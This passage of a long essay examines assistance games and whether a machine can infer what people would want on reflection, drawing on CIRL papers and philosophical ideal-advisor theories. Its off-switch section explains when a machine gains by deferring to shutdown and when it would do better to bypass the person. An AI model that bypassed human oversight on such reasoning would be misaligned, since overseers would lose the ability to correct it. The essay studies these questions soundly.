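# Assistance Games and Reflective Preferences: Can a Machine Infer What People Would Want on Reflection?

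## What is the reward parameter, and who is assumed to know it?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person whose goals it does not know. The person and the machine act in the same environment and share a single reward, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows what they want, but the machine has to infer it, mostly from what the person does. Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the model because the older approach, in which a designer specifies the machine's objective in advance, goes wrong easily. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, for example, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

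The model assumes that people know what they want, but they do not always. One response is to define the hidden goal as what the person would want after reflection, or with full information. Whether such a goal exists, and whether a machine could infer it from how people behave now, are questions for philosophy as much as for computer science.

### The game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition on which later work builds. Fern and colleagues had published a relative of it in 2014, with a hidden goal and a helpful machine, but they modelled the person as part of the environment. In the 2016 version the person is a player with moves of their own to plan. Later papers use "assistance game" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" (CIRL) as two names for the same thing. The game consists of:

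- a set of states s, each a description of the world at one moment;
- a set of actions a_H for the human and another, a_R, for the machine;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that turns a state, a pair of actions and a parameter into a number;
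- a prior P₀, which is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Before play begins, a starting state and a value of θ are drawn from the prior. The human observes θ and the machine does not. At each step, both players see the current state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). A good pair of strategies has a high expected sum of discounted rewards. The human's strategy may depend on θ, while the machine's can depend only on what the machine has seen.

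The reward parameter can be almost anything that determines what counts as success, such as a number that weighs paperclips against staples, the blueprint of a house, or a set of tests that a computer program should pass. The reward always belongs to the person. In an assistance game, a machine that learns that someone likes coffee in the morning is rewarded when that person gets coffee. If it adopted the person's goal as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself.

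The machine only needs to keep one thing from the past, a probability for each possible θ, which researchers call its belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and this belief. So the practical question is how the belief should change when the person does something.

### From choices to preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer the reward function behind observed behavior, the reverse of planning, which produces behavior from a reward function. Many reward functions usually fit the same behavior, and none can be ruled in or out without a human model, which is an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions.

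The simplest human model has the person always choosing the best option. It is brittle: one cup of tea taken by mistake would prove for good that the person does not prefer coffee. Most work therefore uses a softer rule, under which people choose better options more often without always choosing the best. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, write it as

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a; θ)),

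where Q is the value of action a in state s to a person with parameter θ. A person who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational. The number β sets how reliable they are. As β approaches 0 they choose at random, whatever they like, and as β grows without limit they choose only among the best options.

For example, a person might choose between coffee and tea, with two possible values of θ: either coffee is worth 1 to them and tea 0, or the reverse. Here β is 1 and the machine starts with even odds. A Boltzmann-rational coffee lover picks coffee with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and a tea lover picks it with probability 0.27. When the machine sees the person pick coffee once, it uses Bayes' rule to multiply the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, e (about 2.72), which gives a probability of 0.73 that the person prefers coffee. Each further coffee multiplies the odds by e again, so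 three in a row bring the odds to about 20 to 1 and the probability to 0.95. A tea divides the odds by e, so one coffee followed by one tea returns them to even.

These figures depend on β. At β = 5, seeing the person choose coffee once would raise the machine's probability above 0.99. At β = 0, it would learn nothing from a thousand choices. Assuming the person is too competent can hurt learning, and so can assuming too little competence. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the machine assumed its teacher to be, and the machine did best at a middle setting. When it expected optimal behavior, many values of θ predicted the same path, so the teacher could not show it which value was correct.

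The calculation also assumes that the person's liking produced the choice, though no number in it represents this assumption. The 0.73 is the chance that a person who likes coffee, and acts on that liking, chooses coffee. The machine can infer the liking from the choice because of this assumption. If the person had chosen coffee by tossing a coin, the machine would still have put the probability that they like coffee at 0.73.

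### Teaching, asking and deferring

Assistance games are appealing largely because maximizing the shared reward produces three kinds of behavior that nobody has to program in. Each is useful because the human has information that the machine lacks.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the human's role as teacher with an example about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to them and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the machine would make two staples. The machine, which cannot tell a slight preference from a strong one, would then make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person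 gives up 0.02 on the first move and gains 4.1 on the second. In general, making only staples yields 92 × (1 − θ) and making both yields 51. The same comparison holds for paperclips, so the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The person can work this out only if they can tell that their own θ is 0.49 and not 0.9.

The value of asking can be calculated in the same way. With even odds, a machine that makes a drink at once gets it right half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5. If it asks first and the person answers correctly, the reward is 1 minus a penalty for bothering them, so asking is better as long as the penalty is below 0.5. After three coffees, asking could raise the expected reward by at most 0.05, before subtracting the penalty. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information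 Reasoning*, build this comparison into assistants based on language models. Their method, REVOIR, asks only when it estimates that asking has a higher value than acting. On ADAPT, a test in which an assistant plans household tasks to suit a user, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences. A model trained specially to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions.

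But those users were language models, and the researchers had written each one's intent into its instructions, so each had an answer to every question about what it wanted. If the machine asks the tea-or-coffee question of a real person who has no idea and answers at random, its expected reward is still 0.5, minus the penalty for asking.

Deferring matters most for safety, since it concerns whether a machine would let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces it to one decision. A machine has a plan but does not know U, the plan's worth to the person. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

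Suppose the machine assigns the plan a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Carrying it out has an expected value of 2. Waiting for the person's decision has an expected value of 6, provided that the person knows whether the plan is good and vetoes it if it is bad. So the machine gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone. The general theorem is that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad.

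The gain shrinks as the person's judgment gets worse. If the person in this example makes the wrong call 40 percent of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2, the same as going ahead unasked. Beyond that error rate, the machine does better to bypass the person. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a machine's reason to defer comes from its uncertainty about the person's preferences together with the assumption that the person is good at acting on them. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), sets up the same condition, with the plan's utility "unknown to R but known to H", where R is the robot and H the human.

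### The same assumption, ten years on

Later assistance games are much larger than the office-supplies example, but in most of them the human still knows θ. The largest so far is probably in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), where an assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft. Here θ is a blueprint, a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, whereas earlier games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each block in the right place adds 1 to the reward, and each block in the wrong place subtracts 1. Only the player can see the blueprint.

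In simulation, a program trained to imitate human players finished 71 percent of the house on its own, with about 200 block placements and removals. With the assistant, it finished 80 percent with 158. Real players also needed fewer actions when the assistant helped. This is good evidence that a machine can infer a very complicated θ from somebody who has the plans in front of them, but it doesn't test whether a machine can do so when somebody is making up the house as they go along.

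*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) drops the requirement that θ stay the same throughout. Each round has a new θ. The human observes it and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both collect the reward. The paper gives learning methods for both players that in the long run secure at least about 63 percent of the reward of the best fixed pair of strategies. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The human may want coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday, but always knows what they want that day. The whole sequence of wants is fixed before the first round, so nothing the assistant does can change it.

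In the other July paper, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac keep θ fixed and ask how fast a machine can learn it. They show that plain IRL limits how much the robot can learn. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. Shape A requires the next block to go at the side, while for shape B the side and the top are equally good. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted A would always do this, and someone who wanted B would do it half the time, so a robot that began with a 30 percent belief in A rises only to 46 percent and goes on to build B. Even a perfectly rational person could do no better, because the limit comes from the robot's assumption that people act as though nobody were watching. A robot that expects to be taught would reason that a person who wanted B would have used the top to avoid confusion, and so would take the side block as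 a sign of A. This works because the person knows that they want A before placing the first block.

Related research makes the same assumption. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, look for ways to measure how much power people keep when they work alongside AI systems. In their model, the human has one goal from a finite list and acts on it, and the robot has no access to that goal. They measure how much an observer could learn about the goal from what happens, which is zero if the person would behave the same way whatever the goal was.

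Nobody seems to think that the human literally observes θ at the start. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was asked how realistic this assumption was on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. He said that, like all models, it was "wrong but perhaps useful", and described a case where it fails. A machine that sees someone choose coffee over tea can make them coffee next time. But if that person is a child, or a visitor from a society that has neither drink, the choice is very weak evidence of what they like, because they have yet to find out themselves.

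*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes a person organizing a desk who tries different arrangements to see what works. A helper who counted how often they used each one would mistake an experiment for a preference. Similarly, a woman with two job offers, one in her home town and one abroad, might accept the first on Monday, withdraw on Wednesday, and still not know which she would rather have.

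## What changes when the parameter means what a person would want on reflection?

The woman with two job offers is a problem for assistance games because the human in the game has to observe θ, and she has no settled preference to observe. One possible solution is to keep the game but let θ stand for the job she would want after thinking it through. Then there can be a right answer for the machine to look for while she is still changing her mind.

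### Three readings of θ

Suppose a smoker has a household assistant that does her weekly shopping, and she puts cigarettes on the list. She has never tried an e-cigarette, but she would like it better if she did. If she learned what smoking was likely to do to her, and thought hard about how she wanted to spend the next thirty years, she would decide to give up nicotine. An assistant that shops for what she wants now buys cigarettes. One that shops for what she would like after trying everything buys an e-cigarette, and one that shops for what she would want on reflection buys neither.

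A person's current preference, θ_now, is what she wants now. It drives her behavior, so a machine that uses an ordinary human model, such as Boltzmann rationality, infers θ_now from what she does.

Her preferences after trying the options depend on tastes that she already has but hasn't yet discovered. In *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping control of advanced AI, Russell (2019) uses the example of durian, a fruit that some people find delicious and others compare to sewage. He had avoided tasting it so that he could write about it without knowing whether he would like it. He couldn't find out just by thinking, but he could by eating some, and he might by comparing his DNA with that of people who love it.

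A smoker's reflective preference, θ*, is what she would want after some stated process of reflection, or with full information. Philosophers disagree about what the process should be, and the choice of process can change θ*. θ* need not be the healthy choice. Another smoker who knew the same facts might decide on reflection that the pleasure was worth the risk, and then his θ* would be to go on smoking. If the first smoker has a θ* at all, she already has it when she buys cigarettes, whether or not she ever reflects.

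### Russell's two lives

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper that defined the game, comes close to the reflective reading. He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a future life the reader might lead, in enough detail to amount to "a virtual experience". The reader prefers whichever life they would then choose, unless they are indifferent. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) gives the technical version, "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", which means a ranking of gambles whose outcomes are whole courses of events.

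Russell defines preferences over whole lives because everyday choices are too poorly described to reveal much. In his example, a careers counselor asks a school-leaver called Alice whether she would rather be a librarian or a coal miner. She may not know how she feels about coal dust and book dust, and she can't work out how she would make the best of either career or know how long the local mine will stay open. Russell treats her answer as some evidence of her preference, but not as the preference itself. The two films, each showing one possible future life in detail, would remove all of these doubts.

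The smoker's choice between two films, each showing one of her possible lives to its end, would be her θ* if information were all she lacked. But Russell holds that which life you prefer depends on "who you are now", and he compares the question to whether you will like durian. That puts his definition somewhere between trying and reflecting. The smoker judges both lives by the tastes she already has, and nobody asks her whether she wants to have those tastes. She might crave a cigarette throughout both films and choose the smoking life, yet come to a different view after a year of thinking about it.

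Russell does not present his definition as reflective, either. He wants machines to learn "the current preferences of current humans", not one idealized set. He does think that some ways of changing one's preferences are better than others, and he suggests that machines might learn which ways people find acceptable, such as traveling or spending time alone to think about life. This is the closest he comes to θ*, but he offers it as an answer to the problem of changing preferences, not as part of his definition.

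*Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, an online summary of the book, objects that there are too many possible lives for a person to grasp, and that even a very powerful computer would have to simplify them, with no obvious place to start. Russell accepts that nobody could watch the films, but he expects that in many cases a clear preference would emerge long before the viewer had seen every detail. He adds that to avoid catastrophe it is enough that adults can recognize a catastrophic future when somebody describes it to them. That seems right for human extinction, but it is less help with the smoker, whose two lives each have advantages.

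Russell also writes that if a preference had no effect on any "actual or hypothetical choice", it would probably be meaningless to say that it exists. So a preference can exist because of a choice that the person would make but never does, and θ* is such a preference. But Russell's third principle for designing machines is that the ultimate source of information about preferences is human behavior, which consists of the choices people do make. Any reflective reading therefore has to face the inference problem of whether the choices people make can reveal the ones they would make but never do.

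### A target without a method

A commenter on the same online summary found Russell's proposal very similar to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. The comparison is a good one, and the two ideas share a limit, since both describe what an AI should aim at but not how to train one to do so. Extrapolated volition describes the aim in prose, while an assistance game describes it in mathematics. An assistance game determines which strategies are best given a prior, a human model and a reward function, but it does not supply the prior or the human model.

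In his *Alignment Newsletter* summary of *Human Compatible*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed with much of the book but thought a model relating preferences to behavior "sounds extremely hard to get completely right". He hoped people could use the off switch to correct the model's errors as they came up, though he wasn't sure this would be enough.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) that assistance games were supposed to spare designers from having to write down people's preferences correctly on the first try. Now, he wrote, designers have to get the rules for working out those preferences right on the first try instead. Russell replied that this is still progress, because writing an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct is much better than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky granted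 that a rule for learning preferences, and even for idealizing them, would almost certainly be much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he denied that anybody knows such a rule.

Russell's analogy works less well for θ* than for θ_now. Anyone can check a square root by squaring it, but checking a machine's estimate of what the smoker would want on reflection requires the result of her reflection, and anyone who had that would hardly need the estimate.

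### The case for the reflective reading

The best reason to aim at θ* anyway is that people's wants can be mistakes. Russell points out that when the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he made at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, and it would be absurd to infer that he wanted to lose. A human model that allows for errors can handle this case while θ still stands for θ_now, because Lee wanted to win all along. The smoker is a harder case because she wants cigarettes and gets them, so her action is not an error. The machine can treat the want itself as a mistake only if θ means something other than her current want. Alexander gives a more alarming example. On his worst days he has occasionally wished that the world did not exist, and he is glad that no superintelligence was there to carry out the wish.

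The reflective reading also lets θ stay constant, as the 2016 definition requires when it calls the parameter "static". If the smoker quits in January, starts again in March and quits again in June, her θ_now has changed three times, so a game with a static θ_now does not describe her. Her θ* may have been the same all year. Russell asks whether a machine should try to help the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average over time. If the 2022 person and the 2035 person would reach the same conclusion on reflection, a machine that aims at θ* doesn't have to choose between them.

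If the assistant's reward depended on a fixed θ*, it would also gain nothing by changing what the smoker currently wants. According to Russell, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media change users' preferences to make their clicks easier to predict. An assistant whose reward depended on the smoker's wants at each moment could similarly gain by making her easier to please.

Letting the parameter θ* stand for what a person would want on reflection seems to leave the structure of the game unchanged. The states, actions, transition rule and discount factor stay the same. The prior becomes a distribution over θ*, and the reward, which both players still share, becomes R(s, a_H, a_R; θ*).

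### Neither player observes θ*

If θ* is what the smoker would want on reflection, one phrase in the definition no longer holds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reward parameters as "only observed by H", the human, but the smoker does not observe θ*. Shah's summary contains a similar tension. He attributes the machine's uncertainty to the fact that "we ourselves don't know what our objectives are", then says the 2016 paper captures this by assuming that only the human knows the reward. The two statements are compatible if not knowing our objectives means being unable to write them down, just as a person may be unable to specify a good house and still know one when they see it. But the smoker can't write down her θ* or recognize it on sight.

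The start of the game therefore has an extra step. Chance picks θ*, and then picks θ_now with probability P(θ_now | θ*). This conditional probability is the model of reflection, which assumes how what people want now relates to what they would want after reflecting. The human observes only θ_now, and the machine observes neither. The machine can still learn about the reward from the human, who has only partial information about it.

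#### Reducing two players to one

In the simplest case, the main theorem of the 2016 paper is weakened least. It turns the two-player game into a problem for one decision maker. The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players see and gives each a rule for acting on their private information. The coordinator can't see θ, but θ is the only private information in the game and never changes, so the coordinator only has to track the state of the world and the possible values of θ. With 1,000 states and three values of θ, there are 3,000 combinations. In general, when two cooperating players each have private information, the known methods take time that grows doubly exponentially.

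Suppose that the smoker's θ_now is all she will ever know about her θ*. Then the reduction still works. For each θ_now, one averages the reward over what people with that θ_now would want on reflection:

R̄(s, a_H, a_R; θ_now) = Σ P(θ* | θ_now) × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ*),

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ*. The result is an ordinary assistance game, with θ_now in the place of θ and R̄ as the reward. The human observes θ_now, so the 2016 theorems apply to it without any change.

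The price is easy to see with made-up numbers. Say that according to the designer's model, 70 percent of people who want cigarettes now would want to quit on reflection. The assistant either renews the weekly order or cancels it, and earns 1 if its action matches θ* and 0 otherwise. For anyone who wants cigarettes now, canceling has an expected reward of 0.7 and renewing 0.3. The assistant cancels everybody's order, including the orders of the 30 percent who would think it over and go on smoking. One of them might protest every week for a year. The protests are evidence that this person wants cigarettes now, which the assistant had already worked out, and they leave the 70 percent where it was. (Whether it ought to give in anyway is a separate question.)

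Russell writes that, in general, when nobody can resolve an uncertainty about objectives, one can average over it to get a single definite objective. He adds that this no longer holds once more evidence about the objective can arrive. Assistance games were meant to replace fixed objectives, but in this version the machine has a fixed objective for each θ_now, and the designer's model of reflection determines that objective.

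The human can escape this by learning more about θ* during the game, but that complicates the reduction. The smoker gains new private information whenever she thinks, reads, or notices how she feels in the evening. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in the general two-player problem the coordinator has to track each player's whole history of observations. If every day leaves her either glad or sorry that she smoked, there are more than a billion possible histories after 30 days. The problem will often be smaller. For example, if only the number of sorry days matters, there are 31 cases. And if she truthfully told the assistant every evening how she felt, the two would share the whole history, and the coordinator would see it too.

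The machine may also have private information. Russell imagines one that detects a strong genetic dislike of durian in a woman who has never tried it, and so knows her taste while she "remains completely in the dark". In the 2016 game, the optimal strategies depend on the human being able to work out what the machine believes about θ, which she can do because she has seen everything it has seen. She can't do this once the machine has evidence of its own. The machine then also has a reason to tell her about herself, which it never has in the original game because the human already knows θ.

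#### Teaching

Teaching depends on the human's knowledge more directly. In the office-supplies example, the person with θ = 0.49 made one of each item to stop the machine from making 90 staples. Suppose 0.49 is only their best guess, and that on reflection they would settle on 0.19 or 0.79 with equal probability. The reward is linear in θ, so only the average matters, and it is still 0.49. The person therefore makes one of each. They teach as well as anybody could, but the machine learns only their guess, so it makes 50 of each, for a total worth 51. If they had known the answer, they would have made two of the item they favored and the machine 90 more, for a total worth 74.5 if θ were 0.19 and 72.7 if it were 0.79.

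This person at least knows that 0.49 is a guess, and acts for the sake of θ*. The smoker probably doesn't. Her current preference drives what she does, so she will take trouble to teach the assistant her brand and the shop that stocks it. The better she teaches, the more certain the assistant becomes of θ_now. The two still formally receive the same reward, but they pursue different goals, and the 2016 results about optimal pairs of strategies apply to players who pursue the same one.

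If she acts only on θ_now and never plans around θ*, she can be treated as part of the machine's environment, as in the 2014 model by Fern and colleagues. This makes the calculation easier, because only the machine has a strategy to choose, but it leaves out any attempt by her to teach the machine.

### What a partly informed human would need

A version of the game for someone like the smoker needs a prior over θ* and a model of reflection, P(θ_now | θ*), which the 2016 definition did not need. It also has to specify how she acts when she doesn't fully know what she would want on reflection. If she treats her current wants as evidence that might mislead her, she has a reason to experiment, for instance by going a week without cigarettes, and the assistant has a reason to help her. If she just acts on those wants, the assistant has to learn about θ* from someone who isn't trying to inform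 it.

Most of all, it needs an account of how she finds out more. Russell believes that people's uncertainty about their own preferences causes no "particular problems" for his approach, because they can reduce it by observing their reactions to experiences. In his 2022 essay he notes that researchers can extend assistance games to such people, and he cites *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, in which a person learns what they like from the rewards they experience. This suits the durian case well, because the taste of the fruit is an observation of what θ stands for when it means what a person would like after trying the options.

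No experience directly reveals θ*, what a person would want on reflection. A smoker's enjoyment of her first morning cigarette is good evidence that she likes smoking, but she would like it whether or not she would want to quit on reflection. Her regret at bedtime might be better evidence, or she might just be tired. Before the machine can learn about θ* from her enjoyment or her regret, the designer has to decide how likely each would be in someone who would want to quit on reflection and in someone who would not.

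## What does "on reflection" mean?

To aim a machine at the smoker's θ*, a designer has to decide how much the smoker learns, how long she thinks, and how far the thinking may change her. Philosophers have offered answers since the nineteenth century, mostly while trying to define what is good for a person. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls several of these definitions "Ideal Advisor" accounts, because they depend on how a better-informed version of a person would advise the actual person to live.

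### Eight ways to improve a person

The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick explored the simplest change, which is to let the person see ahead. On this view, something is desirable if a person would desire it given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, takes this phrase as the key to the whole tradition. A smoker may already know the statistics on lung disease, but a perfect forecast would also give her an accurate sense of what it is like to be out of breath at sixty. Nothing else about her changes, and the desires that count are the ones she would have now, given that forecast.

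In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls built on Sidgwick by asking which plan for their whole life a person would choose after careful reflection, knowing all the relevant facts and what it would be like to carry out each plan. The best plan is the one that does most for the person's more fundamental desires. Rawls's rule was to stop deliberating when the likely improvement in the plan is no longer worth the time and effort.

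The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their choices from their "true preferences", which are those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Much depends on the last condition, but it is vague. Two designers could accept it and still disagree about whether a smoker should be craving a cigarette while she decides. Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy, from his theory of what society should promote, even if people would still have them under all three conditions.

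Richard Brandt described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly confronts their desires with relevant information, vividly and at suitable moments. The rational desires are those that survive. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, recounts Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles, who should ask which job he would prefer after this therapy. Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt requires knowledge only of "established facts", while Sidgwick and Peter Railton appeal to perfect or full information.

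Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, sets the most demanding standard. He imagines an actual person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of himself, his circumstances and the relevant laws of nature. This idealized version of A, called A+, also makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. What is good for A depends on what A+ would want A to want.

David Lewis requires much less. He, Michael Smith and Mark Johnston each wrote a paper for *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium on theories that explain value as whatever people would favor under suitable conditions. In Lewis's paper, which has the same title, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Those conditions require a person to imagine fully and accurately what the thing would be like, but Sobel notes that they do not require knowing every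 truth. A smoker could meet this standard without learning any epidemiology if she could accurately imagine life with and without smoking.

According to Copp's *Belief, reason, and motivation* (1997), Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) analyzes right action in terms of what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. For Smith, full rationality includes having true beliefs and making one's desires fit together. A smoker who wants to run a marathon, dislikes being dependent on anything, and wants twenty cigarettes a day might stop wanting the cigarettes when she tries to make her desires coherent, even if she learns no new facts. In his earlier 1989 paper, Smith says that exhaustion, illness or despair can stop people from wanting what they judge best, and that a perfectly rational person is free of such interference.

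Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition to apply to humanity as a whole, but his 2004 paper of that name starts with individuals. If someone wants a diamond and picks box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, their volition in Yudkowsky's sense is for box B. For harder cases, he extends the idea to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and "were more the people we wished we were". He also wants the extrapolation to follow people's own wishes about how to extrapolate. In the extrapolation, the smoker's character might therefore become more like that of the person she would like to be.

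| Account | What changes | What stays fixed | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | Foresight, including how outcomes would feel | The rest of the person's present outlook | The person, with the forecast |
| Rawls | Facts, care, a sense of what each plan is like | More fundamental desires | The person, choosing a plan of life |
| Harsanyi | Facts, care in reasoning, state of mind | No separate list; theorist excludes antisocial wants | The person in that state |
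| Brandt | Established facts, made vivid by repetition | Whatever desires survive the facts | The person after treatment |
| Railton | All facts, imagination, choice of means | The actual person's situation and constitution | The improved self, for the actual self |
| Lewis | Imaginative acquaintance | Knowledge may stay incomplete | "We", a group he has to specify |
| Smith | True beliefs, coherence among desires | The actual person's circumstances | The rational self, for the actual self |
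| Yudkowsky (one person) | Knowledge, speed of thought, character | The person's wishes about how to extrapolate | The extrapolated person, as an AI predicts them |

### What the improved self wants, and for whom

A problem with the last column is that an improved person has different needs from the one who needs help. Suppose the smoker's better-informed self no longer craves nicotine. If the household assistant shops for that person, it leaves cigarettes off the list and buys nothing in their place. The actual smoker then goes into withdrawal and buys a packet herself. If the assistant instead asks what the improved self would want for the actual smoker, who still craves nicotine, it might buy patches so that she can taper off.

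Railton builds the second question into his definition. A+, the idealized version of A, has to say "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's position. Railton explains in a footnote that becoming A+ changes the person, so the interests of A+ may be quite different from A's. For example, A+ presumably wants no more information for himself, since he already has all of it, but he might well want A to look for more. Philosophers use the term "conditional fallacy" for the error of defining a fact about someone by what would be true under conditions that would themselves change that fact. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents Railton's formula as an attempt to avoid this error.

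Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear liquids. On balance, he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, although he does not need a drink himself.

Philosophers who write about reasons for action draw the same contrast. On the "example model", people have reason to do what they would be motivated to do if they were rational. On the "advice model", which Smith prefers, they have reason to do what their rational selves would advise. Johnson's *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational* (1997) defends the example model and argues that the advice model loses the link between a person's reasons and their motives, which these models were meant to capture. Tubert's *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*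 replies that the advisor is, if anything, too closely tied to the actual person's psychology to break the link.

The advice version is clearly better for a machine that has to buy the groceries. The reward in an assistance game depends on what happens to the actual person, so θ* has to rank the things that could happen to her as she is, cravings included. On this reading, θ* records how her improved self would rank the possible futures of her unimproved self. An assistant that instead learned what her improved self would want for her own life could predict those wants accurately and still harm the actual person.

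Railton's definition does not cover everything an assistance game needs. It concerns what is good for a person, but the smoker may also care about other things, such as her sister's health. Railton also accepts that some people may have objective interests in things others find repulsive, and he would rather call these interests morally bad than deny that they can exist. An assistant that served θ* perfectly would serve those interests too, unless its designer added a restriction like Harsanyi's.

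### Correcting beliefs and revising ends

Reflection can change a decision in two ways, one of which is much harder for machines to handle. Suppose a smoker values the pleasure of smoking at 20 and dying early at −100. She believes that smoking gives her a 10 percent chance of dying early, so by her estimate it is worth 20 − 10 = 10, and she smokes. If the true risk is 50 percent, smoking is worth 20 − 50 = −30, and she quits once she learns this. The value she puts on pleasure and on a long life has not changed.

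A second smoker knows that the risk of an early death is 50 percent. Like the first smoker, she values smoking at 20, but she values an early death at −30, so the expected value of smoking is 20 − 15 = 5. She then spends a year thinking about her life, perhaps after the birth of a grandchild, and comes to value an early death at −60. The expected value of smoking is now 20 − 30 = −10, so she quits too, having revised her ends without learning anything new about the risk.

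The assistant doesn't need to predict the first smoker's reflection. If θ records how much she values each outcome, her θ_now and θ* are the same, and her mistake is in her estimate of the risk. An assistant that knew her θ and had better figures could work out that she should quit, and an ordinary assistance game can represent her as long as its human model allows people to act on false beliefs. (In the last section's simpler example, θ recorded whether she wanted cigarettes, so any change of mind looked like a change in θ.) The second smoker's θ does change, from −30 to −60 for an early death, and the assistant would need a model of reflection to predict this, however much medical knowledge it had. Both women buy the same cigarettes every week, so the assistant can't tell from their shopping which of them it is dealing with.

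Some cases are hard to classify. Sobel describes someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if they tried it. They might acquire a new end, or they might have wanted something delicious all along and not known how to get it. Both descriptions fit, and the choice depends on how general an end one attributes to the person. If the end is "a good life", the second smoker had it too, and her year of thinking only corrected her beliefs about what a good life contains. If ends are always described this generally, nobody ever revises one, and the distinction disappears. For an assistance game, the practical solution is to look at the reward function. Reflection corrects beliefs if it changes only the probabilities of the outcomes the function lists, and it revises ends if it changes their values.

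The philosophers' label "full information" can mislead, because information can revise ends as well as correct beliefs. A vivid forecast of breathlessness might itself move the second smoker's figure from −30 to −60. Brandt's treatment works this way, by exposing desires to facts and seeing which survive. Railton observes that people whose beliefs differ sharply typically have different desires too, for instance about careers, and that their desires become more alike as their beliefs do. He thinks a general theory of how beliefs and desires vary together might let us work out a person's objective interests without imagining A+. Such a theory would be a model of reflection in the sense of the last section. Nobody has such a theory, but Railton needed only its possibility to argue that the question has a reasonably definite answer.

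The accounts differ in how much they let reflection change a person. At one end, in the example of the diamond in box B, only a belief has to be corrected. Sidgwick, Lewis, Brandt and Railton let better information and imagination change what a person wants, but they don't require a change of character as such. Under Smith's demand for coherence, a person can lose a desire without learning anything new, and Yudkowsky's phrase about the people we wished we were explicitly allows ends to be revised.

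### Enoch's challenge

Why should any of these improved preferences have authority over the smoker's actual preferences? Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, identifies two intuitions that such theories try to combine. One is that a person's good must be connected in some way to what moves her. The other is that what would move her if she were well informed is an improvement on what moves her in ignorance. David Enoch thinks the second undermines the first.

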